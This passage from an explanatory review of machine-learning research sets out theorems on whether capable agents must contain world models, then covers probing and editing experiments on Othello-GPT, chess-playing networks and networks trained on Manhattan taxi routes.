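For *P* = 0.5, the error is at most √(0.5/50) = 0.1 for an agent that performs as well as possible (δ = 0) on goals up to depth 51. The limit is the same for an agent that may succeed only half as often as the best possible agent (δ = 0.5) if its goals go up to depth 101, since √(0.5/(100 × 0.5)) is also 0.1. For any fixed δ below 1, the limit shrinks towards zero as the goals get deeper. So even an agent that usually fails where a perfect one would succeed must have learned an accurate model, provided its failure rate doesn't grow with the depth of the goals.

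The theorem guarantees much less about rare events. If *P* = 0.01, *n* = 51 and δ = 0, the error may be as large as 0.02, twice the probability. The agent could treat such an event as impossible without violating the bound. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with limited competence need only learn a sparse model of the more common transitions.

The proof only requires the agent to be good at about *n* either-or goals for each transition, not every conceivable goal, and the paper suggests that other sets of simple tasks would also work. The paper proposes that this could explain why training on some tasks can produce competence at others. If the training tasks require knowledge of how the world works, the agent could in principle use the same knowledge for any other task in that world.

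This knowledge isn't a full causal model. Suppose the state of a boiler consists of its temperature and pressure, measured at the same moment. An agent can pursue any goal in the unaltered boiler if it knows how likely each pair of readings is after each action. But these probabilities are nearly always compatible with either temperature affecting pressure or pressure affecting temperature. The direction matters once someone fits a valve that holds the pressure constant. Richens and colleagues combine their theorem with the one from 2024 to show that adapting to changes in the world requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanged one.

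### A test in a small random world

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible results. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random activity and then asked them to choose between goals of various depths. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.066 with goals of depth 10 to 0.031 with goals of depth 200, and deeper goals brought no further improvement. For agents trained on 500 steps, the error fell only from 0.171 to 0.155, because the procedure can't recover knowledge that the agent never had.

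Every agent failed completely at some of the goals. The theorem's assumption has to hold for each goal separately, so the bound gives no guarantee for these agents. The procedure still worked as long as the average failure rate was low, which is encouraging because real agents also tend to have a few tasks they can't do at all.

However, the agents in the experiment built an explicit model from their training data and planned with it. The procedure used only their choices, so the experiment is a fair test of whether it can recover a model that is known to be there. The experiment isn't evidence that agents without a built-in model acquire one; the paper relies on the theorem for that claim.

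### Agents with only immediate goals

The bound isn't useful for goals of depth 1, and Theorem 2 shows that no proof could give a useful one. If an agent is perfect at getting the next state it wants but has no goals beyond that, an observer who knows all its choices can't narrow down any transition probability.

Suppose the agent wants a light to come on at the next step, can pull either of two levers, and pulls the left one. The left lever may work 90% of the time and the right one 10%, or both may work 50% of the time, or both may never work. To choose perfectly, the agent needs to know only that the left lever is at least as likely to work as the right one. The proof uses worlds in which all actions have the same effects, so any choice is perfect and the probability of success could still be anything from 0 to 1. In the button example, by contrast, the agent must compare the lever's probability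 of success with a standard that the observer can vary.

### Agents that randomise and agents that can't see

Theorem 1 covers only agents that see everything and never act at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions. An agent that acts at random may press each button with some probability, so the observer looks for the value of *k* at which the more probable button changes. This works only if δ is below one half, because an agent that chose between A and B by tossing a fair coin would succeed at least half as often as a perfect agent, but its choices would give no information about the lever. The guarantee is also weaker. For *P* = 0.5, goals of depth 51 and no failures, the bound is about 0.18, compared with 0.1 for agents that don't randomise.

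Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. "At most three lights in ten tries" covers 176 different sequences of results, but it is enough to ask the agent to choose between a run of successes and a run of failures. In the lever example, a perfect agent would choose the goal of three failures in a row (34%) over one success (30%), but one success over four failures in a row (24%). These two choices place the lever's probability between about 0.28 and 0.32. For agents that don't randomise, the error from such goals shrinks roughly as (log *n*)/*n*, faster than in the original theorem.

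The extension to agents that can't see the whole state is odder, as Cifuentes acknowledges. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals still refer to the true states and have no deadline, so the agent can wander at random until it happens to have tried the lever ten times. It may achieve the goal without knowing that it has. It needs knowledge only for the first step, when it must pick the likelier alternative. If the goals instead referred to what the agent observes, an agent in such a world could be perfect while knowing nothing about the transitions. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false.

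*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) deals with hidden states more naturally by having the agent bet on what it will observe. Given its history of observations and actions, the agent bets on whether some event will follow a planned series of actions. The simplest bets reveal very little, because an agent that bets on the event might consider it 60% or 99% likely. Nayebi proves that even perfect choices on all bets of this kind can leave the probabilities undetermined.

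The fix is to let the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. If it prefers the bet to a 55% lottery but prefers a 65% lottery to the bet, it must treat the event as about 60% likely. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and an agent that chooses perfectly, the typical error (root mean square) of this estimate is at most 0.05.

Nayebi's theorems also require only a low average failure rate over a set of tasks, not a limit for each task, and they allow the agent to randomise. Under these weaker assumptions, when the state is visible, deeper goals no longer compensate for failures, because part of the error bound depends on the average failure rate and stays the same at any goal depth.

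The recovered probabilities can be used to answer questions at Pearl's level of doing, if choosing an action amounts to intervening on the world, but not questions at the level of imagining. Nayebi proves that they fall short at the level of imagining with the same pair of equations as models A and B in the coin example, whose predictions are the same for every action but differ about what would have happened otherwise. So even a perfect record at these tasks doesn't show that an agent can answer counterfactual questions about a particular case.

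### What an agent has to remember

An agent that can't see the whole state needs some memory of what has happened. Nayebi proves that if two histories end in the same observation but call for opposite, confident bets, an agent whose memory is the same after both must lose some of those bets. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, prove a similar result for agents that have to find out which of several versions of a world they are in. Suppose two versions require different actions in the same state, and every successful agent is likely to pass through that state. Then a nearly perfect agent's memory in that state must usually differ between the versions.

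Yamin and colleagues tested this in a small grid called ForkWorld, where a corridor leads to a fork with one arm going up and one going down. The agent knows which end it should reach, but in one version of the world the controls for up and down are swapped. The agent can only find out whether they are swapped by trying one. They trained each type of network eight times.

| Network | Reached the right end | Accuracy in reading the version from its activations after it had tried an arm and returned |
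|---|---|---|
| No memory | 19% | 50% |
| Sees the last three steps | 88% | 97% |
| Recurrent, sees states | 75% | 97% |
| Recurrent, sees states and actions | 78% | 100% |
| No memory, but told the version | 100% | Not reported |

A recurrent network carries numbers forward from one step to the next. When the networks first reached the fork, nothing had yet revealed the version, so the accuracy of reading it from their activations was at chance. The theorem predicts the later difference between networks with and without memory.

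The success rates are less clear evidence. An agent without memory could have reached the right end half the time by always taking the same arm, so the 19% success rate partly reflects poor training, which Yamin and colleagues attribute to conflicting signals at the fork. Poor training may also explain some of the recurrent networks' failures, because even one that was given the version succeeded only 78% of the time.

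Yamin and colleagues also prove that an observer can sometimes decode the local transition function from an agent's memory. The proof relies heavily on the assumption that the memory contains enough information to predict how well each action would do on a set of additional goals chosen to test what the next state will be. In ForkWorld, a decoder mispredicted 17% of the moves at the fork when it used the memory of the recurrent network that was given only states, compared with 46% for always guessing the most common result. Using the memory of the network that was given only the current state gave no improvement over that guess.

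### What can be recovered and what is used

Richens and colleagues say explicitly that Theorem 1 shows that a world model is encoded in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it, for example to plan. In the lever example, the observer calculates the number 0.3 from the point at which the agent's choices switch. The agent may have estimated the probability and worked out which button was better, or it may have learned by trial and error which button to press for each *k*. The observer would recover the same number in either case, even if the agent's choices came from a lookup table.

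The paper then argues that a sufficiently capable agent's activations must encode a world model, since its policy is a function of them. This argument needs a qualification that the paper omits. When the agent faces the goal with *k* = 3, its activations need only determine whether it presses A or B. The information that shows the probability is about 0.3 is spread across the agent's responses to many different goals. The network as a whole must therefore contain this information, but it need not compute an estimate of the probability on any one occasion.

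For this reason the theorems don't prove that the agent has a world model in the internal sense, which requires a structure that the network uses to produce its output. The results about memory come closer, because they concern what the agent stores. But they only require the agent's memory to differ when the right action differs. Either a complete transcript of past events or a single number recording whether the controls were swapped would meet this requirement.

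The results are stronger in the behavioural sense. An agent that presses the right buttons for every *k* is effectively answering questions about what would happen if it pulled the lever. But it only has to be right about what the goals test. As Nayebi notes, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions that none of its tasks depend on.

### Whether language models meet the conditions

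None of these papers tests its theorem on a language model, so what follows is inference. Language models are now often parts of agents that pursue goals over many steps. Such an agent could come close to meeting the theorems' conditions in a small, stable environment that it can restart, such as a simple computer game. Most of the world isn't like this. In the earlier kitchen example, the agent can't make the broken glass whole again and retry. Much of the world's state is also hidden, and the rules of many human affairs change.

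The condition on failure rates is also demanding. Suppose an agent makes an avoidable, fatal mistake at 1% of its sub-goals. On goals of depth 51, it would succeed about 60% as often as a perfect agent, and for *P* = 0.5 the bound of Theorem 1 would be about 0.13. At depth 101, the bound would improve slightly, to about 0.12. But at depth 501, the agent would almost always fail, and the bound would be 0.39, which is nearly useless. Deeper goals therefore guarantee a more accurate model only if the agent's failure rate doesn't rise too fast as the goals get deeper. The experiment in the random world suggests that the procedure might work even where the bound gives no useful guarantee, but this remains to be shown for language models.

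Researchers could find out by giving a language model the goals in words. Nayebi suggests that the bets against lotteries might suit the most capable agents in open-ended settings, because the bets require no assumptions about how the environment works. Doing well on them would show that the model could predict the events tested. The theorem would add a guarantee about how accurate the model's probabilities were, on average, across those events.

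Training a language model to predict one token at a time doesn't confine it to short-range knowledge. Because each prediction concerns only the next token, a model in its first stage of training looks more like the agent of Theorem 2. But that theorem depends on the agent revealing only which action is best, whereas a language model gives a probability for every possible next token, and its average penalty is lowest when those probabilities are correct. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of any longer passage. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.5 and the token after it 0.2, it gives the pair 0.1.

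If the state is the text so far, and the next state is that text plus one token, an accurate language model is already an approximate transition function. By the definition of Richens and colleagues, it therefore has a world model of text. Neither of their theorems settles whether it also has a model of the glass on the table. The theorems about memory don't settle this either, because a language model's input contains all the preceding text. The model can distinguish a story in which the glass fell on carpet from one in which it fell on tiles simply because the words are different.

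## Networks trained on game records: finding the board inside

It is hard to check whether a language model has a model of the things a text describes, because nobody has a full list of the facts about a kitchen at each point in a story. Researchers have therefore trained small networks on records of board games, using the list of moves as the text and the board as the world it describes. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) proposed chess because anyone can work out the exact position after any list of moves, and the rules determine which moves can come next. Researchers can also score a network's answers to counterfactual questions, since they can change a piece and work out the right answer for the altered board.

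Some of these tests need only prompts. In a notation such as e2e4, which gives the square a piece leaves and the square it reaches, researchers can end a prompt at e2 and check whether the network continues with a square the piece on e2 can move to. Correct answers are evidence of a world model in the behavioural sense, but evidence of one in the internal sense has to come from the network's activations.

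### Othello-GPT

The best-known experiment uses Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A record such as E3, D3, C5 lists only where the players put their discs and leaves out the colours, the flips, and that D3 is next to E3.

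Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in records of Othello games. The network started with random weights and treated the 60 playable squares as 60 unrelated words. One version learned from about 112,000 games between people, and another from 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, the first version's top prediction was an illegal move 5.17% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the second version and 93.29% for an untrained network.

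To test whether the network had memorised games, the researchers removed every game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, from the training data and retrained the network. Its error rate was still only 0.02% on games it hadn't been trained on. Some of the same board positions may have appeared in training, because different orders of moves can lead to the same position, but memorised games can't explain the low error rate.

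### Reading the board with a probe

Li and colleagues ran the network on partial games, saved the 512 activations that one layer produced for the latest move, and paired them with the true board. For each of the 64 squares, they trained a probe, a classifier that predicts from the activations whether the square is black, white or empty. They used 80% of the pairs for training and the rest for scoring. A linear probe can only multiply each activation by a fixed weight and add up the results, while a two-layer probe is a small neural network that can compute more.

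| Othello-GPT version | Linear probe, lowest error in any layer | Two-layer probe, lowest error in any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on human games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Always answering "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. The probes do better than that even on the untrained network, whose activations are a random scrambling of the moves, so the fair baseline for the trained network's 1.7% error rate is the untrained network's 25.4%.

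A low error still proves little by itself. The moves determine the board, so any network that preserves the list of moves also preserves the information needed to work out the board. Mitchell points out in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that a powerful enough probe could work out the board itself. The same kind of probe couldn't recover the board from the untrained network's scrambled version of the moves, which partly answers this objection. But the trained network might only store the moves in a form that is easier for the probe to use. A linear probe is too weak to work out the flips itself, which is why its failure here mattered. No probe can show whether the network uses the information that the probe finds.

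### A definition with three tests

In 2025, Kenneth Li and two of his co-authors on the Othello paper turned these doubts into a formal definition. They split the network at the layer under study and named the parts.

| Symbol | Meaning | In Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| *W* | The world | The game being played |
| α | The observation function, which turns the world into input | Writing down the moves |
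| *X* | The input | The list of moves |
| *f*₁ | The first part of the network | The layers up to the probe |
| *Z* | The activations | 512 numbers |
| *g* | A simple read-out | The probe |
| *M* | The world model | The contents of the 64 squares |
| *f*₂ and *Y* | The rest of the network and its output | The later layers and the predicted move |

The activations contain a world model if, for every state *w* of the world,

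φ₁(*w*) = *g*(*f*₁(α(*w*)))

where φ₁ is the function that picks out the relevant facts about the world directly. In Othello, this means that reading the activations gives the same answer as looking at the board. The equation only has to hold approximately. Both φ₁ and *g* must be simple, and researchers have to decide in advance what counts as simple, such as linear functions for *g*. Without that restriction, *g* could do all the work.

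The definition then adds tests to exclude uninteresting cases. A world model is *learned* if no equally simple function could read *M* straight from the input. In Othello, whether a square is occupied fails this test, because a square outside the centre is occupied exactly when it appears in the list of moves. A probe that finds the empty squares therefore doesn't reveal anything the network had to learn. Colour is different, because a disc can change colour many times and each change depends on the colours of other discs.

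A world model is *emergent* if a simple function can read it from the network's activations but no equally simple function can read it from the output. If researchers trained a network to report every disc's colour, finding the colours inside it would be unsurprising. Othello-GPT only has to output a legal move. There are far more possible boards than possible sets of legal moves, so even a perfect list of legal moves would leave much of the board undetermined.

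Finally, a world model is *causal* if at least some aspect of the output depends on *M*. If *M* determines the whole output, the model is causally complete. Li and colleagues think such a model is unlikely ever to be found in a system like ChatGPT.

All these tests concern the state of the world, not the effects of actions. A network that passed every one would contain a map, in Andreas's comparison, but not necessarily an orrery, because it might not represent how a move changes the board.

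### Editing the board

The 2022 study edited Othello-GPT's activations to test whether the network used its internal board. The researchers chose a square, such as one with a white disc, and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified the disc as black. They had to repeat the edit in several successive layers, because later layers partly restored the original board from information that the edit hadn't changed. Then they let the network finish its prediction.

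If the altered board allowed eight legal moves, for example, they took the network's eight most probable moves and counted both the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. In 1,000 test cases, the edited network made 0.12 errors on average. The unedited network's predictions, scored against the same altered boards, averaged 2.68 errors. The edits therefore changed nearly all the predictions that should have changed.

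In another 1,000 cases, which used boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce, the edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.59 to 0.06. No training game could have reached these boards, so the network can't have learned which moves usually follow them. Making the edit amounts to asking the network which moves would be legal if a particular disc were black and everything else stayed the same. This resembles an intervention in a structural causal model.

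This is only a partial counterfactual test, though. The researchers changed the network's activations instead of describing an altered board in its input, so the result doesn't show that the network could answer a counterfactual question posed that way. The test also covers only the step from a board to its legal moves. A network could pass and still fail to flip the right discs as play continued from the altered board.

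### Mine and yours instead of black and white

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, explained why the earlier linear probes had failed. They trained linear probes to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player to move. Accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%.

The two descriptions contain the same information if one knows whose turn it is, but no linear function can compute a disc's color from its owner and the turn. A disc is black if it belongs to the player to move and that player is black, or if it belongs to the opponent and the player to move is white. The earlier probes failed because they were trained to classify discs by color, while the network represented them by owner. Their failure shows that a negative result from a probe may reflect the researchers'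 choice of categories more than it reflects the network.

The simpler encoding also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues could change a disc's owner by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations in each layer, which left 0.10 errors on average. Erasing a disc in the same way left an average of 0.02. These results answer the concern that a powerful probe had computed the board itself rather than reading it from the network. Mitchell, who had been unimpressed by the original study, tried with collaborators to disprove the new result and failed.

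The study also found that a linear probe could identify which discs the latest move had flipped. When the researchers removed this signal for one flipped disc, the network's predictions moved towards those that would be correct for the board on which that disc hadn't flipped. The average number of errors, measured against that board, fell from 1.69 to 0.49. The effect was weaker than that of editing the represented board directly, but it concerns what a move changes and not just the current state.

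The internal board doesn't explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board, and more often towards the end. By then most squares are full and a move to an empty one is quite likely to be legal, so a shortcut may be enough. Editing the internal board still changed the predictions late in the game, which suggests that the network uses both the shortcut and the board.

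### Chess networks and human players

These edits worked well on the network trained on random games but poorly on the one trained on human games. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) suspected that there were too few human games. He trained networks on 16 million online chess games, 120 times as many, and had them predict the game records one character at a time.

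The larger network, with 16 layers, made legal moves 99.8% of the time and won 64% of its games against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish. In a sample of 100 games, every game had diverged from all those in the training data by the tenth turn. Linear probes on the network's activations identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with 74.7% for probes on an untrained network.

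Karvonen then found a piece that the network was about to move and deleted it from the activations, leaving the game record unchanged. Without the edit, only 40.5% of the network's moves were legal on a board missing that piece, mostly because the network kept moving it. The edit raised this to 92%. It also blurred the positions of other pieces, so the remaining illegal moves may come from the imprecise edit as well as from gaps in the network's use of the board.

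The network trained on human games learned to represent the players' skill as well as the board, because both affect the next move. A linear probe could tell players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for an untrained network. Adding the direction for high skill to the activations raised the network's win rate from 16.7% to 43.2% in games that began with 20 random moves. The random opening had probably led the network to represent the players as weak and predict weak moves.

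### Many local rules

A linear probe can show that a network represents the board, but not how the network computes it. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) traced some of the computation and found many small rules, each tied to particular squares. One rule, for instance, marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's if a player has just moved to A4 and the squares B4 and C4 are occupied. The rule is wrong when B4 or C4 isn't the opponent's, and later layers then have to correct the error.

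Other neurons responded to patterns that make a particular move legal. Othello has 1,036 such patterns, and single neurons in three of the layers identified about three quarters of them almost perfectly. Some neurons mainly tracked how far the game had gone, which is useful because corner squares are never legal in the first few moves. Lin and colleagues called their work an interim report. Their best guess was that the network had only a collection of heuristics, but they couldn't rule out that it also had a compact algorithm.

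Two replies posted under the report question what the finding implies. One gives the example of a circuit that adds numbers in parallel. Each part does a trivial operation that doesn't look like an algorithm, but a short description can specify the whole circuit. Someone who looked at the parts one by one might mistake them for a set of unrelated checks. On this view, the finding's implications depend on whether a short description could generate all of Othello-GPT's rules, which the report didn't test.

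The other reply is that this kind of network can't update the last board to get the next one, as a person would. It must work out each board largely afresh from the moves, because each layer can draw only on what lower layers computed for earlier moves. If the network finishes its board in layer 6, it can use the finished board for move 20 only in layer 7, when the board for move 21 is already finished too. Updating the board move by move could take 60 steps, but the network has only eight layers.

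This makes local rules less surprising, but it also means that Othello-GPT doesn't contain the usual kind of transition function. It represents the board accurately and computes that representation with many rules. Mitchell thinks such rules couldn't adapt to a ten-by-ten board, though a person who knows the game easily could. A later section discusses whether enough heuristics can amount to a model, which depends partly on what "model" means.

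Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, measured how much of the network's behaviour local rules explain. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board predicted the neuron's activity well. When they switched off the neurons that matched a pattern, a move lost more probability if that pattern made it legal than if a different pattern did. But outside the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.8% in the control cases. So the network uses the local rules, but they account for only part of what it does.

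### Other networks and other rules

The early results came from one small network design. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello records, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, which has about seven billion parameters. After training on all 20-odd million random games, fewer than 0.1% of each model's moves were illegal. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, their error rates were between 2.8% and 6.2%. Earlier training on ordinary language often raised error rates. On the human games, it raised GPT-2's from 5.6% to 13.6%, though it slightly lowered Mistral's.

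After a suitable rotation, the internal features of different models closely resembled one another. Yuan and Søgaard regard this as stronger evidence for a world model than the probes provided. The similarity shows that the result doesn't depend on one design, but two networks could resemble each other because they store the moves in similar ways. Probes and edits compare a network with the board itself, so they are better evidence that the network represents the board.

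Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained single networks on mixtures of standard Othello and variants with different rules, including one in which a move flips only the outermost two of the trapped discs. The same list of moves can be legal in both games but lead to different boards. The networks used nearly the same encoding of the board for both games, and edits based on one game's probe worked almost as well in the other. They also encoded which game was more likely being played, mainly in the middle layers.

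Chawla and colleagues could switch the rules the network applied by editing this second signal. They gave it records that fitted both games and measured the probability it assigned to moves legal in only one of them. Before the edit, 48% of that probability went to moves legal only in standard Othello. An edit towards the standard game raised this share to 68%, and an edit towards the variant cut it to 1%. Of all the board-game experiments, this comes closest to changing a rule instead of a state. But the network had learned both games from millions of examples, so the edit switched it between familiar rules and did not require it to work out the consequences of a new one.

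*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) reports that a network trained to solve Sudoku encodes the larger parts of the grid that the rules apply to, instead of having one feature for each cell. Someone who probed only for single cells could miss this.

### Why a network would represent the board at all

Othello-GPT has to predict only the next move, so it isn't obvious why it should represent squares that don't affect that move. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) compares an ordinary Othello network with a "myopic" one, whose training doesn't reward computations at one move for helping to predict later ones. The myopic network represented the board much less well, which suggests that the ordinary network represents part of the board because doing so helps with later predictions. This loosely fits the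 earlier theorem that agents with only immediate goals needn't learn how their world works. However, the myopic network also trained less stably and predicted worse, so poor training may explain why it represented the board poorly.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that the network in the chess program Leela Chess Zero represents good future moves and that, in some positions, its choice of move depends heavily on them. This evidence concerns the effects of actions, which the 2025 definition leaves out. But Leela learned to play strong chess from board positions, not to continue written records, so the result doesn't show that predicting text produces look-ahead.

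### Legal games that produce illegal moves

The strongest evidence against a reliable board model comes from games against opponents that try to induce illegal moves. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 chess networks on six collections of games with four training methods. The networks trained on the larger collections made legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time on ordinary test games. Each network then played an opponent that always chose the legal move most likely to draw an illegal reply.

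Every network made illegal moves against this opponent. One trained on ten million random games made an illegal move in 97% of its games. Another, trained only to predict the next token in 16 million human games, did so in just under 40%, but in 86% when the games began with 60 random moves. Its apparent grasp of the rules depended partly on how closely the games resembled those people play.

A single illegal move counts as failure here, which is a much stricter standard than average accuracy. Many networks broke down abruptly once a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the networks lack an abstract board. But networks of this design usually learn a separate code for each position in the text, and some of the failures may have occurred because the codes for later positions were never trained.

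Their other finding is harder to explain away. They used probes to read the board from each network's activations and chose moves that made the probe's reading as wrong as possible. This was a poor way to cause illegal moves. When the networks trained on large collections did make one, it was usually illegal even on the board the probe read, so the network made it even though the correct board was available in its activations.

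Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the probed board has little or no causal role in most of their networks. That seems to conflict with the successful edits, but they probed only the last layer, where the network has nearly finished choosing its move. Karvonen's probes recovered the board most accurately at layer 6 of an 8-layer network and layer 12 of a 16-layer one. The last layer could hold a leftover copy of a board that the network used earlier. The two sets of results are compatible if the networks use the board for most moves but apply the rules to it imperfectly in unusual positions. Editing the middle layers during these hostile games would test that explanation.

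Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, looked for the rules of Othello in Othello-GPT's activations. After an illegal move, linear probes could identify whether the player had used an occupied square, failed to trap a disc or moved out of turn. The activations therefore contain information about violations as well as positions, but the study did not edit them to test whether the network uses it. The study also found that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves rises to about 7% near the end of a game. The 0.01% error rate does not reflect this because it counts only the top prediction.

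### From boards to ordinary text

These experiments show that a network given only sequences of tokens, and trained only to predict the next one, can form a representation of the underlying state and use it. Editing the network's representation of a single disc changes its predicted moves to match what would be legal on the edited board. That result is hard to reconcile with the view that predicting text can never produce more than surface statistics.

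The Othello results are much weaker evidence about how often models trained on ordinary text learn to represent the situation a text describes, because Othello is an unusually favourable case. The record determines the board exactly, and a mistake about the board soon leads to mistakes in the predictions. A story about a kitchen leaves out most of the facts about it, and a model can usually continue the story well without knowing them. The amount of data also matters. The Othello network trained on human games represented the board much less accurately than the one trained on 20 million random games, and few subjects in ordinary text have anything like 20 million complete, error-free records.

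The random games also avoid the problem of the hospital records, in which doctors gave the drug mainly to patients it would help. A program chose each move at random, so the training data amounts to a huge series of randomised experiments on the board. Each token is also the action that changes the board, so predicting what follows a move in the record is the same as predicting what would follow if someone made it. Ordinary text, by contrast, mostly reports actions that people took for their own reasons. Karvonen's human games are a little more like ordinary text, since the moves also carry information about the players.

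A large language model also deals with many subjects. Li and colleagues expect researchers to find at most local world models in such a system, which work for some kinds of input and not for others. These are harder to find because nobody can list the variables of a conversation the way they can list the 64 squares of a board. A probe can also easily miss a representation when researchers look for the wrong categories, as happened with black and white. The opposite error is possible too, because counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear map of some geographical facts. A probe that finds a map inside a language model may therefore be reading something that was already in the input.

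## Networks trained on routes and orbits: accurate prediction without the expected model

Many tests of the board-game networks count how often a predicted move is legal, but a system can do well on that count with no model of the game. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* with a version of Connect Four in which two players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes legal moves more than 99% of the time, because a move is illegal only when its column is full.

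Vafa and colleagues prove that a network has recovered all the rules if it gets the set of legal next tokens right in every situation, but a network that is only nearly right may not have. They therefore designed tests that cover more than the next move, and applied them mainly to taxi routes.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

The researchers took the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides and generated routes between them on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They wrote each route as a short text that gave the start, the destination and a list of compass directions, such as "north, northeast, east". The training data did not include the map. They trained one network on 2.9 million shortest routes, another on 31 million "noisy" routes that were shortest under simulated traffic, and a third on 91 million random walks.

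All three networks predicted a legal turn almost every time. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time for pairs of starts and destinations that weren't in its training data.

If two routes end at the same corner and have the same destination, any series of turns that is possible after one is also possible after the other. To measure *compression*, Vafa and colleagues picked two such routes and had the network generate 30 continuations of one. The network passed only if it gave every turn in all 30 continuations a probability above 1% when they followed the other route.

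If two routes end at different corners, some sequence of turns must be possible after only one of them. Suppose a taxi can go north from both corner A and corner B, but can then turn east only if it came from A. The sequence "north, east" then separates the two corners. *Distinction recall* is the share of sequences possible only from A that the network accepts after the route to A and rejects after the route to B. *Distinction precision* is the share that really are possible only from A, among the sequences that the network accepts only after the route to A.

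| Training routes | Legal next turn | Location read by a linear probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Nearly 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest | Nearly 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | Nearly 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A perfect map would score 1 on the last three measures. The random-walk network almost always distinguished different corners, but it failed the compression test half the time, treating two routes to the same corner differently. When the researchers compared only the next turn, it passed that test every time, so the inconsistencies appeared only in later turns.

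### An impossible map and forced detours

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that each network's routes implied. They kept the real intersections and drew a real street wherever a route followed one, and an invented street wherever a route made an impossible turn. The random-walk network's map had streets that started in one direction and led in another, and some that would have needed flyovers. For comparison, they randomly corrupted correct routes at the network's error rate. The map from those routes looked much more like Manhattan, so the network's errors weren't just random.

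They then replaced some of each network's turns with randomly chosen legal ones to simulate detours. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the training data average about 40 tokens, so replacing 1% of turns would affect about a third of routes. Since 31% failed, a single detour was probably enough to make most of the affected routes fail. Shortest routes never contain detours, so training on them never required the network to continue from a wrong turn. A network could therefore have an excellent training score without being able to recover from one, which a driver with a map could do.

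The same measures showed a similar difference between two networks trained on Othello. The one trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression, and the one trained on championship games scored 0.00.

Vafa and colleagues also tested eight general-purpose language models on puzzles about who sits where among three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. They then gave the models two sets of clues that allowed the same arrangements and asked whether a further statement was possible. GPT-4's answers for the two sets matched throughout in only 21% of cases, and the best model, a version of Qwen 1.5, scored 53%. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and each judgment came from a separate chain of written reasoning, so some mismatches may reflect lapses in reasoning rather than an incoherent world model.

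### A street map inside the taxi network

Insufficient training caused part of the random-walk network's poor performance. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained on the same data six times instead of once. With ordinary next-token training, the compression score reached 0.65, and 85% of routes remained valid when detours were forced at 75% of turns. They also trained a network to predict its own next activations from its current ones and the next token, which raised these figures to 0.71 and 95%.

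Changing the training objective helped much less on the shortest routes. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict up to eight turns ahead and added penalties to keep the networks' activations consistent, but compression rose only from 0.11 to 0.14. Whatever the objective, networks seem to learn a map poorly from data that almost never show a taxi off its best route.

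Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the original study's random-walk network. For each intersection, they averaged the activations over many rides that passed through it, subtracted the overall average, and used the result as a code for that intersection. By finding the code closest to the network's activations, they could identify the taxi's location 99.7% of the time.

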